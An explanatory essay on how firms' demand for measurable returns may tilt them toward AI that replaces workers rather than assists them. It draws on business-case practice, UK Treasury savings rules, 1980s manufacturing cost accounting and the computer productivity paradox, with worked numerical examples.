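# How the demand for measurable returns shapes which AI applications firms deploy

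## The claim and the terms it rests on

Return on investment (ROI) is the gain from a project minus its cost, divided by its cost. Firms use it to compare projects as different as a new warehouse and a software licence, and they now apply it to artificial intelligence. Some gains from AI are easy to measure this way. When a firm stops paying a salary, its accounts show exactly how much it saved. Other gains are harder to measure. If AI helps a clerk make fewer mistakes, the employer may benefit a good deal, but its accounts do not record the mistakes avoided. The claim is that this difference leads firms to favour uses of AI that replace workers over uses that assist them.

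The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made an early version of this claim in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argued that technologists, executives and policy-makers all face excess incentives to replace human labour, and he gave two reasons related to accounting for executives. Substituting a machine for a worker in a known task brings an "easily measurable performance improvement", and labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget. The pressure to show results has since grown. 61% of chief executives feel increasing pressure to show returns on AI, according to Search Engine Journal, which cites a December 2025 Fortune report.

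### How a firm approves spending

A manager who wants to buy an AI system usually has to write a business case, which sets out what the project will cost, what it should bring in and when. The budget holder, the manager who answers for the money, has to agree to it. The finance department checks the figures, and for larger sums the chief financial officer (CFO) or the board decides. Alongside return on investment (ROI), they look at the payback period, the time a project takes to earn back its cost. A system that costs $200,000 and brings in $400,000 evenly over its first year has an ROI of 100% for that year and a payback period of six months.

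The advisory firm ADAPT says in *AI business cases will fail until CIOs and CFOs agree on value* that a CFO should be able to find five things in such a case: the business metric, its current level, the person responsible, the pool of costs it affects and when the return is expected. Gains other than lower costs can qualify. A contact centre that uses AI to summarise calls might point to more queries settled at the first attempt, or to fewer customers leaving, but someone has to show how the minutes saved led to that result.

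Firms had the same difficulty with office computers. Peter Sassone's *Cost Benefit Analysis of Information Systems* (1988) surveyed the methods they used to justify these systems, and observed that the costs were immediate and certain while the benefits were often distant and intangible. Perhaps the most common method compared the price of a system with the expenses it would displace. The data were usually available, an auditor could follow the calculations, and top management understood them quickly. The method suited systems that replaced clerks, but by 1988 firms were mostly installing systems that helped professionals with their work. These displaced no costs, so the method was of little use for evaluating them.

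Accountants call a gain a hard saving if it lowers a recorded expense. A soft saving, such as time freed or fewer errors, does not by itself change the accounts. British public bodies call hard savings "cashable" or "cash releasing" and soft savings "non-cashable" or "non-cash releasing". HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) gives the example of an office where ten people handle 100 customer queries an hour. A new IT system raises that to 150 while the budget stays the same, so the saving is soft. If the office had kept to 100 queries an hour, seven people could have done the work and the budget could have shrunk. HM Treasury describes the distinction as "one of choice" because the manager decides whether to take the gain from the same software as output or as cash.

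Soft savings can still be recorded when someone insists on it. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that audited government savings for 2021-22 were £4.4 billion, of which £3.4 billion were cashable and about £1 billion were not.

### Automation and augmentation

Automation means using AI to do a task in place of a person. Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task better or faster. A customer-service model that reads complaints and drafts replies can be used for either. If an employee reads, corrects and sends each draft, the firm has augmented the employee. If the firm lets the model send the replies, it has automated the task, though the switch may require little more than changing a permission setting.

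Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has tried both arrangements on its marketplace Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which the company gave randomly chosen customer-service agents an AI assistant. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a message, which the agent could send, change or ignore. Chats became shorter and customers' ratings rose. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly, and service got worse among the agents who had previously earned the best ratings.

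*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the other arrangement. In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI system resolve certain standard queries on its own, with workers monitoring it and able to take over. The same workers kept answering the remaining queries themselves. Chats again became shorter, but ratings fell substantially for the queries the AI was allowed to handle. Workers gave more attention to the chats they still handled, and quality across all chats did not change materially. The two experiments covered different mixes of queries, so comparing them does not show which arrangement is better, but they do show that one company built both from large language models.

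In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call a step augmented when a person checks the AI's output, and automated when the output goes into the next step unchecked. In their example, a data scientist asks an AI for a report. The AI fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts the text, and the data scientist checks only the draft, so the request automates the first two steps and augments the third.

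Both words therefore describe tasks, and neither determines how many people a firm employs. Alibaba's workers carried on with other chats after the AI took over part of their queue. A firm can also give everyone a drafting assistant, which is augmentation by any definition, and then employ fewer people. So the argument about measurable returns covers a firm's decisions about which kind of AI to deploy and what to do with the time it frees.

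How often firms have a real choice between substitution and augmentation is uncertain. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model classify 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies, counting robots and ordinary software as well as AI. Of the tasks that current technology could feasibly take over to some degree, roughly 45% to 55% allowed both substitution and augmentation, with neither clearly predominating. Budgeting habits could therefore influence the choice in many cases. But tasks suited only to substitution outnumbered those suited only to augmentation in every country, so part of any tilt toward automation could come from the nature of the work.

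*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction "conceptually vague" and "empirically undertested". The criticism is fair when people sort whole technologies or companies into one category or the other. It is weaker for a single task, where an observer can see who writes the reply and who sends it. Augmentation is also not necessarily good for workers. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give the example of an electric cable stripper, which lets an electrician finish sooner. They point out that the electrician's pay may rise or fall, since faster work can also lower the price of an installation.

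### Two meanings of "measurable"

People who say that firms automate "what they can measure" may mean either the measurability of returns or the checkability of output. Measurability of returns is how easily a firm can record the financial gain from a project and credit it to that project. Checkability of output is how cheaply and quickly someone can tell whether a piece of work is right.

A firm can sometimes measure the return on AI translation without being able to check the output. Suppose a manufacturer pays an agency $80,000 a year to translate its manuals into Korean, then cancels the contract and uses an AI system. The saving is plain because the agency's invoices stop. But if nobody at the firm reads Korean, they can't tell whether a safety warning has lost its "not". With software repair, the output is often easier to check than the return is to measure. Suppose an engineer uses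 AI to fix a fault in the program that sales staff use to look up stock. A set of tests shows within seconds whether the program now returns the right numbers. The sales staff waste fewer minutes, and perhaps a customer or two stays on the line, but the firm can only guess what that is worth in dollars.

Much of the economic writing on AI concerns whether its work can be checked. Daron Acemoglu's macroeconomic model, as the International Center for Law & Economics summarises it in *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), separates tasks with objective verification, which AI learns easily, from tasks that need judgement in context. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu predict "measurability-biased technical change", in which AI can automate any task that yields data, however complex, and having people verify the results becomes a cost in its own right. On either account,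 AI might spread first through work that produces plenty of numbers, even if no manager ever calculated an ROI. Call centres log every conversation and also have large payrolls, so automation there fits both these accounts and the argument about returns, which makes it weak evidence for the latter.

### A hundred staff and two hours a week

Take an office of a hundred people who each cost their employer $100,000 a year, $10 million in all. An AI assistant saves each of them two hours of a 40-hour week, which is 5% of their time. The simplest way to price this is to multiply the time saved by the cost of the staff:

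100 × 5% × $100,000 = $500,000 a year

Sassone knew the method as "time savings times salary", and described it in 1988 as increasingly popular.

If everyone stays, payroll remains $10 million and the $500,000 is a soft saving. The firm wants to know the value of the extra work but cannot measure it, so it counts the hours saved as a proxy measure. If the employer instead removes five posts, the remaining 95 people, each working 40 hours a week, can cover the work, which now takes 3,800 hours a week instead of 4,000. Payroll then falls by $500,000, which is a hard saving.

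Suppose the assistant costs $200,000 a year and saves the same number of hours whether or not the firm cuts jobs. If the firm cuts five posts, the ROI is ($500,000 − $200,000) / $200,000, or 150%, ignoring the cost of dismissals. If it keeps everyone, a finance department that counts only recorded savings gets ($0 − $200,000) / $200,000, or −100%.

Neither figure measures changes in the quality of the work. The hundred might have spent their two hours checking contracts more carefully or, in Sassone's example, standing at the water cooler. The 95 have no slack left and may be making more errors. Sassone pointed out that the method assumes a worker is worth exactly what the worker costs, and that workers spread freed time across their duties by a fixed rule. He thought that in practice it understated the value of office systems, sometimes by a wide margin. Search Engine Journal describes the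 opposite problem, in which the saved hours go into email and meetings and the CFO finds no effect on revenue. Because the estimate can be too low or too high, a finance department has some reason to discount the soft figure, and is biased only if it discounts it more than the uncertainty warrants.

### The argument and what would count against it

The full argument has four premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

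1. Firms can record the gains from replacing workers more easily than the gains from assisting them.
2. The people who approve spending favour gains they can record.
3. Firms therefore deploy more replacement than its true returns would justify.
4. The excess adds to job displacement and weakens human oversight of AI.

The premise about recording compares replacement with assistance, and evidence could undermine either side of the comparison. Firms might measure the effects of assistance well. Alibaba's researchers used random assignment to estimate how the drafting assistant affected speed, ratings and repeat contacts, although a higher rating still has to be given a monetary value. Savings from replacement might also be less certain than they look, if the firm then has to pay for overtime or contractors, or loses customers. HM Treasury lets a department report a cash-releasing saving only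 when it is net of unplanned costs elsewhere and has not harmed performance. A firm that applied those two tests would find it much harder to count a dismissed worker's salary as a saving.

The cleanest test of whether approvers prefer recordable gains would give finance staff pairs of proposals with the same expected gain and the same risk, where only one gain would appear in the accounts. Equal approval rates would count against the premise. So would large sums spent on AI assistants without a business case, which is why data on what firms fund matter here. Sassone noted that experimental systems in his day needed no cost justification, and he expected the same to be true of desktop computers within about five years, once firms issued them by rule, as they did company cars. An AI licence that every employee receives on the first day likewise needs no cost justification.

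The step to excessive replacement is the easiest to challenge, because it needs an estimate of true returns and because other causes could produce the same excess. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several causes but do not include measurement. Managers may automate to weaken a union or to capture the premium that indispensable workers earn; AI developers may keep building the automation products they already know how to sell; and the field's ambition to match all human abilities may draw effort away from tools that assist workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds competition as another cause. In its model, each firm automates to take market share from its rivals, but all expand equally and the gains cancel out, leaving more automation than would be efficient.

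These rival explanations differ from the measurement argument in who loses. A firm that automates to hold down wages may profit at its workers' expense, whereas a firm misled by its own accounts forgoes profit. If measurement is the cause, firms that learn to record the gains from assistance should shift toward it and do better as a result. If they still replace people at the same rate, the cause probably lies elsewhere. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objected to the proposals of Acemoglu and colleagues, arguing that a technology's effects are hard to predict and that economists should first identify what the market fails to price. One candidate, on the measurement argument, is the value of better work by people who keep their jobs.

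Fewer workers would be displaced than the argument implies if firms moved people to other work when AI took over their tasks, or if cheaper service brought in enough new business to keep them employed. The concern about oversight, like the rest of the argument, depends on some effects being easier to measure than others. A reviewer's salary is a recorded expense, but the errors a reviewer catches mostly go unrecorded. It would count against this concern if firms kept their reviewers through rounds of cost-cutting without being legally required to, or if automated work had no more undetected errors after the reviewers left. Evidence about undetected errors is hard to get because firms that stop reviewing work no longer track the errors they miss.

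## How accounting came to favour savings in labour

American manufacturers had a similar argument in the 1980s, when deciding whether to buy robots and computer-controlled machine tools. The most ambitious form was computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), in which linked computers run a factory's design, scheduling and machining. A flexible manufacturing system (FMS) was smaller, joining a few machine tools with automatic handling equipment so that they could switch between parts without a long stop. Accountants, engineers and business-school professors wrote a great deal about how firms justified these purchases, so the period is a good test of the premise that savings from replacing workers are easier to record than other gains.

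Many of the critics came from accounting. In 1983, according to the magazine strategy+business, a Westinghouse executive pointed Robert Kaplan, then dean of Carnegie Mellon's business school, to an article called "Managing Our Way to Economic Decline". In a paper that year, Kaplan urged researchers to develop measures of quality, flexibility and delivery, and to wean senior managers off simple, short-term financial figures. He thought management accounting was partly to blame for the lead foreign manufacturers had gained, according to a summary of the paper by Taylor (2004).

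### Overhead that followed labour

Accountants can trace some factory costs directly to a product, such as its materials and its direct labour (the wages of the people who work on it). Overhead covers nearly everything else, including maintenance, purchasing, engineering and rent, which are shared by many products. Factories commonly divided overhead among products in proportion to direct labour. They calculated total overhead as a percentage of total direct wages, called the burden rate, and charged each product that percentage of its own direct wages.

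The method was reasonable when direct labour was the largest manufacturing cost. By the mid-1980s direct labour no longer was, according to *Management Accounting in the Future Manufacturing Environment*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Toward a New Era in U.S. Manufacturing* (1986). In highly automated plants, it had fallen to 5% of total cost or much less. Burden rates had reached 500%, and 1,000% to 2,000% in those plants.

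Suppose a factory pays $100,000 a month in direct wages and $1 million in overhead, so its burden rate is 1,000%. It makes one pump that needs $20 of hand assembly and hardly any machine time, and another that needs only $5 of labour but occupies an expensive machine for two hours. At that rate, its accountants assign $200 of overhead to the hand-assembled pump and $50 to the machined one, although the machined pump causes far more of the overhead. The hand-assembled pump can then look unprofitable, and the firm may drop it even though it makes money.

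The same arithmetic exaggerates the gain from removing workers. If a manager cuts $10,000 of direct labour from one department, that department's reported costs fall by $110,000, because it is also charged $100,000 less overhead. But the firm saves only the $10,000 in wages, since the factory still pays for the same buildings, machines and engineers. When the accountants next calculate the burden rate, they spread $1 million of overhead over $90,000 of wages, so the rate rises to 1,111% and they charge the difference to other departments.

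In a passage from *The Productivity Paradox* (1986) reprinted in *Resolving the paradox* (2012), Wickham Skinner of Harvard Business School argued that controls built around direct labour made quality, delivery and customer service secondary. He said the reward system then drove managers toward goals that represented "only a small fraction of total costs", while most of the money went on overhead and purchased materials. Skinner thought conventional cost-cutting could supply at most about a fifth of a manufacturer's competitive advantage. The rest had to come from new equipment and processes and from decisions about the structure of production, such as which plants to run and what to make in them.

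*Relevance Lost* (1987), by H. Thomas Johnson and Kaplan, gives a historical explanation of why firms kept such accounts. Nineteenth-century firms had developed cost records to help them run their mills and railways. According to a guide to the book on the reference site Management And Accounting Web, companies began to make varied products by complex processes between 1880 and 1910, and needed better information about each one. In the twentieth century, however, external financial reporting came to dominate. An auditor wants to know how much of the year's manufacturing cost belongs to goods sold and how much to goods still in stock. A crude burden rate is adequate for that, because overcharging one pump and undercharging another largely cancel out in the total.

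The National Academies Press appendix also gives monthly profit statements as the main reason for the system. According to the appendix, each month's cost report typically appeared in the middle of the following month, too late to help control costs. On this account, the emphasis on labour was left over from older factories and the needs of auditors, and did not come from a finding that labour offered the largest savings.

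### Investment cases that left out quality and speed

According to the appendix, the separate procedures firms used to approve new machines had three faults. Firms emphasised "easily quantified savings in labor, materials, or energy". They often counted these savings for only a year or two. They also assumed that a firm which did not invest would go on selling as much as before, even if its competitors bought the new machines. Counting only the labour that CIM saved understated its return, because CIM also improved quality, reduced stock and floor space, shortened lead times (the wait between an order and its delivery) and made it easier to change a product's design.

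The appendix lists materials and energy as well as labour, so approvers seem to have favoured whatever already had a price and a record, rather than labour in particular.

Kaplan took up the problem in *Must CIM Be Justified by Faith Alone?* (1986), and his answer was no. He defended the standard method, discounted cash flow, and criticised the way firms applied it. The method treats a dollar received next year as worth less than a dollar today. For a machine that costs C and brings in S each year for n years, with a yearly discount rate r, the net present value (NPV) is:

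NPV = S/(1 + r) + S/(1 + r)² + … + S/(1 + r)ⁿ − C

If the NPV is positive, the machine is worth more than it costs. Suppose a machine costs $1 million, lasts six years and saves $200,000 a year in wages. The sales manager believes that faster delivery will bring in another $100,000 a year in profit, but cannot prove it. The decision then depends on whether the finance department agrees to count that extra profit.

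| Gains counted | Yearly gain | Years counted | Discount rate | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $200,000 | 6 | 10% | −$129,000 |
| Wages and faster delivery | $300,000 | 6 | 10% | +$307,000 |
| Wages and faster delivery | $300,000 | 3 | 10% | −$254,000 |
| Wages and faster delivery | $300,000 | 6 | 20% | −$2,300 |

A good investment can look bad if the calculation leaves out soft savings, stops after three years or uses a 20% discount rate. Kaplan complained that many companies demanded returns well above their cost of capital, a practice that most heavily discounts gains that arrive late.

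For gains that nobody could price, Kaplan suggested calculating how much they would have to be worth for the project to break even. In the example, faster delivery needs to be worth only about $29,600 a year. A manager who cannot defend a figure of $100,000 may still be quite sure that the gain exceeds $30,000. Leaving the gain out values it at zero, which is probably a worse estimate. Sassone described the same technique for office systems, but calculated how many clerks a system would have to displace. A system that costs $100,000 a year breaks even if it displaces five clerks at $20,000 each. He found this useful when the likely number was clearly above or below five, and of little help when it was close.

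One of Kaplan's cases shows that a project could eliminate most of an operation's jobs and still earn too low a return for many companies to approve it. Yamazaki, a Japanese machine-tool maker, spent $18 million on a flexible manufacturing system. The operation's workforce fell from 215 to 12, and average processing time fell from 35 days to a day and a half. But recorded savings over two years came to only $6.9 million, of which $3.9 million was a one-time reduction in inventory. Kaplan calculated that if the remaining savings continued at $1.5 million a year for 20 years, the return would still be under 10% a year. Many American companies wanted at least 15%, so they would have rejected the project even though it removed 203 jobs.

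The case also shows that some of the neglected gains were financial, since holding less stock releases cash and a firm can let or sell spare floor space. Another summary on Management And Accounting Web sorts investments into three levels and recommends different criteria for each. Investments at the first level have only direct benefits, such as lower labour costs. Those at the second also have indirect benefits, such as lower administrative costs, and those at the third add intangible ones, such as flexibility. Firms that applied the first level's criteria to every investment missed the intangible gains, which are hard to measure, and some indirect gains that they could have measured with a little effort.

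Ramchandran Jaikumar, also at Harvard, found that American firms were using flexible machines for mass production, while Japanese firms used much the same equipment to make a wider range of parts. In *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986) he compared 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. The average American system made 10 different parts and the average Japanese one made 93. The Japanese firms also introduced 22 new parts for every one that the American firms introduced.

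This would be expected if managers had justified the machines by labour cost per part, since that calculation leaves out the value of being able to make more kinds of part. But Jaikumar mainly blamed management and skills. Engineers made up more than 40% of the workforce at the Japanese companies he studied, against 8% at the American ones. The American firms had invested too little in people who could reprogram and improve the systems. Their accounts may have encouraged this, because training is recorded as an expense immediately, but Jaikumar's comparison cannot separate the effect of the accounts from that of the skills.

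### Pricing an office worker's time

In offices, computers more often assisted people who were going to keep their jobs. The Government of Canada (1981) insisted that office technology was meant to make managers and professionals more productive, but observed that much of what vendors called office automation was really another way to automate clerical work. According to the National Research Council's *Organizational Linkages* (1994), vendors had sold computing by promising fewer or cheaper workers.

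Firms increasingly estimated the value of these systems as "time savings times salary", the method used in the earlier example of a hundred office staff. Sassone explained the reasoning that people who save time and keep their jobs must be doing more work, and that this work is worth what they are paid for those hours. This is true only if more work of equal value is waiting and the firm already employs the right number of each type of worker.

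A more direct approach was to model how a system would affect revenue. A sales team that spends less time on paperwork, for instance, has more time to sell. Sassone thought this approach was sound in principle but hard to verify afterwards. If a model forecasts a 10% rise in revenue, its author can claim that any later revenue figure is 10% higher than it would have been without the system. Savings on salaries are easier to verify, because the firm can check whether it has stopped paying them.

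Sassone's own alternative, the work value model, prices an hour by the kind of work the person does in it. The model begins with a record of how staff spend their time. He gave this example:

| Staff | Managerial work | Professional work | Clerical work | Unproductive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Professionals | 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Secretaries | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

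The model then assumes that firms deploy their staff rationally, so that each person's mix of work is worth what the person costs. Suppose secretaries cost $20 an hour, professionals $40 and managers $60. A secretary does 48 minutes of clerical work in an hour, so an hour of clerical work must be worth $25. The other values follow:

- Clerical work (C): 0.8C = $20, so C = $25
- Professional work (P): 0.7P + 0.2 × $25 = $40, so P = $50
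- Managerial work (M): 0.5M + 0.2 × $50 + 0.2 × $25 = $60, so M = $90

If a computer takes over four hours of a professional's clerical work each week, "time savings times salary" values this at 4 × $40, or $160. The work value model gives $200 if the professional spends those hours on professional work, $100 if they go to other clerical work, and zero if they go to nothing in particular. The salary method gives $160 in every case, so it is a poor measure of how well the firm has used the time.

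Sassone admitted that his model needed a lot of information about how people worked and was hard to explain in a management briefing. Baseline, a business technology magazine, later published a simpler calculator that multiplied the salary estimate by a correction factor. The factor was close to 100% for line workers, 70% to 90% for sales representatives and 50% or less for marketing staff. In its worked example, 20 marketing employees costing $54,000 each save a tenth of their time, worth $108,000 before correction. Baseline applied a factor of 80% to get $86,400, although its own guideline for marketing staff would have given $54,000 at most. An approver could reasonably be wary of a soft saving that changes this much with the choice of factor.

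### What firms lost when they cut support staff

While studying the benefits of office computers, Sassone came across a drawback of using them to reduce staff. From 1985 he carried out 20 case studies in departments of five large American corporations. He published the results in 1992, and the computer scientist and author Cal Newport describes them in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*. Managers and professionals were spending much of their time on tasks that lower-paid staff could have done. Senior people in one marketing department spent more than a day a week preparing charts for presentations. Corporate bankers at a large commercial bank spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients.

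Computers were a major reason, among several, that companies could employ fewer secretaries, because managers could now type letters and draw charts themselves. Sassone estimated that a typical office could save more than 15% of its payroll, about $7,400 per employee per year, and still produce the same amount of valuable work if it employed more support workers and fewer managers and professionals.

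The hourly values above show how dismissing a secretary could lose a firm money. Dismissing one who works 40 hours a week saves $800. If professionals give up professional work to do the secretary's 32 hours of clerical work, the firm loses 32 × $50, or $1,600. The dismissal saves money only if computers eliminate more than half of those 32 hours. The payroll shows the $800 saving either way, but it does not show the loss, because the professionals earn the same salaries while doing less professional work.

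Sassone's estimate rests on a small sample of twenty departments in five corporations, and the 15% comes from comparing a typical department with a more specialised one. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the work value model, which infers the value of work by assuming that firms already deploy their staff rationally. If a typical office could cut its payroll by 15% without losing output, that assumption was wrong. Even so, the case studies are useful evidence because they go beyond the complaint that firms overlooked soft gains and suggest that firms lost more than they saved when they pursued recorded savings.

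### Attempts to fix the accounts

By the late 1980s accountants had begun to offer remedies. Activity-based costing, which Kaplan developed with Robin Cooper, charges overhead to products according to the activities that cause it. Suppose the pump factory finds that $600,000 of its $1 million overhead goes on running and maintaining machines for 6,000 hours a month. Each machine-hour then costs $100, and a pump that needs two hours on a machine carries $200 of this overhead instead of $50. The same method works for other costs. The National Academies Press appendix had already proposed charging the cost of production control by the number of times workers set up the machines for a new batch.

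Activity-based costing removes the illusory saving from cutting direct labour. When overhead is no longer allocated in proportion to wages, a manager who cuts $10,000 of labour sees reported costs fall by only $10,000. But the method traces costs, so it doesn't measure the value of a better product or a quicker reply to a customer.

Kaplan tried to fill that gap with the balanced scorecard, which he and David Norton introduced in 1992. It sets financial results beside measures of customer satisfaction, internal operations, and innovation and learning. According to Management And Accounting Web, Kaplan was already arguing by 1984 that employees' skills and customers' loyalty might predict profits better than current financial results did.

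A scorecard makes soft gains visible but does not convert them into money. A manager can report that satisfaction rose from 80% to 85%, but the finance department must still decide what those five points are worth to compare them with a $500,000 cut in payroll. To find out, the firm would have to test whether happier customers spend more. Christopher Ittner and David Larcker found in *Coming Up Short on Nonfinancial Performance Measurement* (2003) that fewer than a quarter of the companies they surveyed consistently did this kind of testing. Even a firm that tries may struggle to attribute the gains to one project, a difficulty the accounting writer Engwall noted in an article summarised by Management And Accounting Web.

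Some people wanted to drop financial tests for advanced machinery and rely on strategic arguments alone. *Justification of Strategic Investments in Flexible Manufacturing Technology* (1992) described opinion as still divided. Johnson eventually broke with Kaplan altogether. He came to believe that managing by accounting targets was itself the mistake, and cited Toyota as a company that succeeded by attending to the work. Kaplan thought the remedy was better measures. Dozens of companies had adopted activity-based costing by the time strategy+business wrote about the disagreement.

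### Automation that the accounts held back

Applying this history to AI is seriously difficult because the gains that 1980s accounts left out were mostly gains from automation. A flexible manufacturing system replaced machinists and also improved quality, so a firm that ignored the quality gains was less likely to buy the system and more likely to keep the machinists. The consultant Noble (1989) wrote in *Techniques for Cost Justifying CIM* that many companies had held back from computer-integrated manufacturing because its cost was hard to justify. She wanted firms to change how they justified investments so that they could automate more.

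The factory record therefore only partly supports the first premise. It shows that within a single project, firms counted wages saved more readily than better quality or faster delivery. But the critics were comparing automation with no investment at all, so the record does not show firms choosing between a machine that replaces a worker and one that assists the same worker.

Bias against soft savings could slow automation in factories but encourage it in offices, and labour's share of total cost may explain the difference. If direct labour is 5% of a product's cost, eliminating all of it saves $5 on a product that costs $100 to make, which will seldom pay for an expensive robot. In an office where salaries are 70% of costs, removing one post in ten saves $7 of every $100 spent. An approver who counts only wages would therefore often reject the robot and accept the office cuts.

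Other obstacles besides accounting also slowed factory automation. The market-research firm INPUT (1986) blamed technology that was changing faster than industry could put it to use, confused managers, and resistance to change. Amana Refrigeration expected to need three years to train its departments in a single production-planning system. General Motors, which had been an enthusiastic buyer, cancelled $80 million of robot orders, and its robotics joint venture, GMF, shrank from 700 staff to 500. A more generous business case would not have solved these practical problems.

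Firms may have been right to reject some of these projects. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Integrated Manufacturing* argued that CIM rested on flawed assumptions and could lock in bad practice. It advised companies to reorganise first and to buy flexible technology only as a last resort. If that was right, a finance director who refused to count flexibility sometimes saved the firm from an expensive mistake. Nobody knows how large the gap was, for the 1980s as a whole, between what firms counted and what they would have gained, although such a gap is easy to show in a worked example.

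### Savings that are easy to count and easy to get wrong

A recorded saving can also overstate what the firm gained. Suppose a department dismisses an employee who costs $60,000 a year and records a saving of $60,000. The firm pays $30,000 in severance, which it books as a one-off restructuring charge outside the department's budget. A few months later, another department spends $20,000 on a contractor to correct errors that the employee used to catch. The firm is $10,000 better off in the first year, but the first department still reports a saving of $60,000.

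Later years may look better because severance is paid only once, or worse if the employee knew things that nobody had written down. A technician may know which supplier's valves tend to leak, but the accounts don't record the value of that knowledge. If the firm starts buying the wrong valves after the technician leaves, the cost will appear under repairs or lost orders, and nothing in the accounts will link it to the dismissal. HM Treasury's rule that departments must subtract unplanned costs elsewhere is meant to catch such effects, but it works only if someone notices them.

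Gross savings in labour are easier to measure than net savings. A finance department can look up in a few minutes how much the firm has stopped paying in wages. To work out the net saving, it also has to estimate the value of the work lost when the employee left, which is about as hard as estimating the value of better work by someone who stayed.

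## What the computer productivity paradox showed about uncounted gains

Economists had a similar problem measuring what computers had done for whole industries. American businesses spent heavily on information technology (IT) in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1990 they bought about $61 billion of hardware. Yet productivity, the amount produced for a given amount of labour and capital, was growing more slowly than in the decades before. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, remarked in 1987 that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The puzzle became known as the productivity paradox.

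The computer productivity paradox is consistent with the premise that gains from assisting workers are hard to record, but it does not prove it. The statistics would have shown little gain from computers whether they had made office staff much better at their jobs in ways nobody could count or had done little good.

### Studies that could not find the gains

In *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, the sociologist Paul Attewell (1994) reviewed the studies that had looked for productivity gains from computers. Some followed one sector over time, while others compared industries or firms within an industry.

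Stephen Roach, an economist at Morgan Stanley, had expected productivity in the service sector to surge as firms bought equipment for their office staff. Instead, white-collar productivity grew by 0.7% a year between 1982 and 1987, and ended the period no higher than in the mid-1960s. Roach complained that executives were "rolling the dice" and putting up with internal measurement systems that could not show whether their spending was paying off.

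Gary Loveman examined 60 business units of large American and European manufacturers from 1978 to 1984. He estimated how much output rose when a unit spent more on IT, allowing for changes in wages, other investment and organisation. In most of his models, the estimated increase was zero.

Paul Osterman compared 40 industries between 1972 and 1978 and found that when an industry's stock of computers grew by 10%, its clerical employment fell by 1.8%, after allowing for changes in output. Managerial employment also fell, but by less.

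Peter Weill studied 33 business units that made valves and divided their IT spending from 1982 to 1987 by purpose. Transactional systems, which handled work such as order entry and paying suppliers, took 22% of the money. The units that spent more on them earned a higher return on their assets and employed fewer people outside production for a given level of sales. Weill found no general link between performance and spending on strategic systems, which were meant to win customers, for instance by letting sales staff promise an accurate delivery date. He also found no general link for informational systems such as email and accounting, which took 56% of the money.

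The clearest effects therefore came from systems that did countable clerical work, as the measurement argument predicts, but these studies support it only modestly. Weill did not report how large the transactional effect was, and samples of 33 or 60 can easily miss a real gain. He also judged the strategic systems by return on assets, which should eventually have risen if accurate delivery dates had brought in profitable orders, even if nobody could trace those orders to the system. The strategic systems may therefore simply have worked less well.

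### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, sorted the possible explanations into mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement.

Managers usually credited IT with better quality, more variety, faster response and better service. Brynjolfsson pointed out that official statistics and most firms' accounts record these gains poorly. A clothing maker that uses computers to offer more colours and sizes may please its customers, but shorter production runs raise its unit costs, so it looks less productive than a rival that makes one kind of shirt. Cash machines could even lower a bank's measured productivity, because customers who used them wrote fewer cheques. Researchers start by assuming that nothing has improved, and they keep that assumption when they have no measure of an improvement.

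Gains could go uncounted because they had not arrived yet. In one survey, many executives said they expected to wait as long as five years for an IT investment to pay off.

Redistribution means one firm gains at another's expense. Attewell gives the example of American Hospital Supply, which put ordering terminals in its customers' purchasing departments. Its sales grew from $915 million in 1974 to $3.4 billion in 1984, but gross profit stayed at 34% of sales and operating expenses at 25%. The company grew without becoming more efficient, and part of its growth probably came from rivals. Its finance department could measure the extra sales as a return, though the economy may have gained little.

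Mismanagement is another explanation. Firms may have bought systems that did not pay for themselves, or failed to turn the time the systems saved into more output. Managers found the benefits as hard to measure as researchers did, so such mistakes could last for years.

Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement might account for most of the gap between what people expected of computers and what they found. He also showed that people had expected too much of the national figures. The country's stock of IT was worth about 10% of a year's output. If it earned 20% a year, it would add 2% to output. Firms had taken about 30 years to build up that stock, so it would have added an average of about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth, too little to distinguish from the effects of oil prices and recessions.

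### Larger samples and reorganised workplaces

Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt then studied several hundred large American firms, using data from 1987 to 1991. *New Evidence on the Returns to Information Systems* reported that spending on computers had contributed substantially to firms' output. The result differed partly because they had data on more firms and more recent years. Data on individual firms also capture some gains that industry statistics miss. If one bank offers better service than its competitors, customers move to it and its revenue rises, even when the statistics for banking as a whole show no change.

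This complicates the premise about recording gains, because some of the benefit was in the firms' revenue all along. Brynjolfsson and Hitt could detect it by comparing hundreds of firms that had spent different amounts on computers. A single finance department still found it hard to credit extra revenue to one system, as Sassone had described.

The returns also depended on what else a firm changed. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt combined data on computers with a survey of how large firms organised their work. Computers were worth more in firms that also used teams, let employees make more decisions and hired more skilled people. Well-run firms may simply have done all of these things, so the pattern does not prove that reorganising made the computers more valuable. But it resembles what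 happened with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for about twenty years, until owners put up new buildings where they could arrange machines to suit the flow of work. In older factories, machines had stood wherever the shafts from a steam engine or waterwheel could reach them.

Economists call this kind of spending complementary investment. It covers the training, redesigned work and data that a technology needs before it produces a return. Firms record most of it as an expense in the year they spend the money, although the benefits may last for years.

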